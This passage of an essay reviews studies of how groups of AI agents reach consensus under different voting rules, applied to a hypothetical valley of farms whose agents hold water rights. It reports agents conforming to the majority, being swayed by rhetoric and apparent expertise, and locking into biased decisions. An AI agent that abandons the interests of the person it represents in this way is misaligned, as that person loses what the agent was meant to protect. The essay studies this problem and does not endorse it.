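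| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 27.8 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 55.2 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for reading comprehension, where they measure overlap with the correct answer. The level of agreement required made little difference, but the choice between consensus and voting made a large difference on two of the tests. This is a weak test of thresholds because, with three agents, any supermajority rule requires either two votes, like a majority, or three, like unanimity. Kaesberg and colleagues set their supermajority threshold at more than 66 percent, which two out of three agents just meet.

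Unanimity also barely slowed the agents. The consensus rules needed only 1.42 rounds on average. Requiring stricter agreement did help when a reading passage contained no answer, perhaps because one doubtful agent could stop the others from inventing one. Approval voting, in which agents may support as many answers as they like, ended without a decision in 59 percent of cases. The agents often approved every answer, which produced ties.

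Agreement is harder in larger groups. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. Although no agent had a reason to prefer one number to another, and none was trying to disrupt the group, only 41.6 percent of runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with 16, and most failed runs ran out of time. The larger of the two models reached valid agreement in 67.4 percent of runs, against 15.8 percent for the smaller. Mentioning that some agents might be malicious lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

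*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that such groups can fail even when the number of malicious agents is small enough for a conventional algorithm to guarantee agreement. The failure then comes from the models' behavior, not the task. A consent system could use a conventional algorithm to count consent, but the algorithm could not make anyone agree.

An experiment with rival preferences resembles the valley more closely. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) gave 36 agents up to 50 rounds to agree unanimously on red or blue. Half of them would earn £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half the reverse. If they failed to agree, they all got nothing. Six open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6 percent. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180, although it played under a different mix of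 conditions. Human groups in similar experiments had succeeded between 18 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the set-up.

ChatGPT 5.6-sol did better largely because it held to its own position less and followed the majority among its neighbours more readily. That is useful when everyone loses from disagreement, but a farmer might not want an agent that gives up her water because most other agents have agreed to. The players in this game also earned nothing without an agreement, whereas the farms keep their water, so real incumbents would have less reason to give way.

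Other experiments cast doubt on the assumption that agents consent independently. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), the number of opponents, their apparent expertise, the length of their arguments and their rhetorical style all influenced the final decisions of agents acting on someone's behalf. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that a shared bias and a tendency to conform can together lock a group into a biased decision, and that mixing different kinds of agent reduces the problem. If one model represented all 100 farms, requiring consent from every farm might be little different from requiring it from one.

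Consent can also change soon after an agent gives it. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the older model Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of 100 answers on a knowledge test after seeing what other agents had written, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one. Ruan and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that accepts an agreement only after it has remained stable. A water system could do the same so that a farm's agent would not lose a right because of one unstable answer.

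These studies measure accuracy, speed or how often agents agree, but not entrenchment, and no published experiment with AI agents seems to have measured it directly. The nearest may be *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), which found that language models in simulated conversations can reproduce people's bias towards the status quo. However, that bias comes from the people choosing, not the voting rule.

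Researchers could test for entrenchment directly by giving groups of agents the same preferences about two water rules, starting half the groups with one rule in force and half with the other, and varying the threshold. If each rule survived more often when it was the starting rule, the difference would measure entrenchment. Repeating the test with an expiry date, or with a vote on the existing rule, would show how much each change reduces entrenchment.

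### Vetoes with time limits and reviews

In March 2026, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues proposed in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that universities, funders and other institutions be able to stop the military use of AI research when they identify a credible risk. The veto would be subject to time limits and reviews, and would cover the transfer and deployment of research but not inquiry or publication. The paper does not apply the exemption for publication consistently, since one of its sample grant conditions requires a committee to review some research before it is published.

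Their sample charter for a university creates a committee of three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto needs five of the eight votes. The committee has 30 days to decide once someone raises a case, and it must publish its reasons. Researchers can appeal to a separate board, which can reverse the decision if it finds a procedural or factual error. The committee also reviews every veto each year.

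In the valley, a change fails unless the holders agree to it, whereas under this charter a transfer apparently goes ahead unless five members agree to stop it. A four-to-four split would therefore let the transfer proceed. The two community representatives need three allies to block a transfer, although Sahoo and colleagues argue that affected communities should hold a veto directly.

The charter allows the committee to revise a veto at the yearly review if circumstances have changed, but does not specify whether keeping the veto or lifting it takes five votes. If four members still support the veto, it lapses in the first case and survives in the second.

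Sahoo and colleagues compare their committees to the boards that review medical research, which can stop a study before it begins. But as they acknowledge, those boards have no control over what others do with published findings. The new committees would have to control later use, and the paper's mathematical model does not settle whether they could, because it assumes that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable.

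A yearly review could still be useful in the valley. Suppose each farm's refusal expires after a year and the system then asks again about moving the canal. If every farm makes a fresh decision each year and agrees with probability 0.99, the chance that all 100 agree at least once in five years is about 90 percent, compared with 37 percent for a single attempt. Asking again achieves nothing if the same farm refuses each time for the same reason. With 1,000 farms, the chance of success in five fresh attempts is only about 1 in 4,600.
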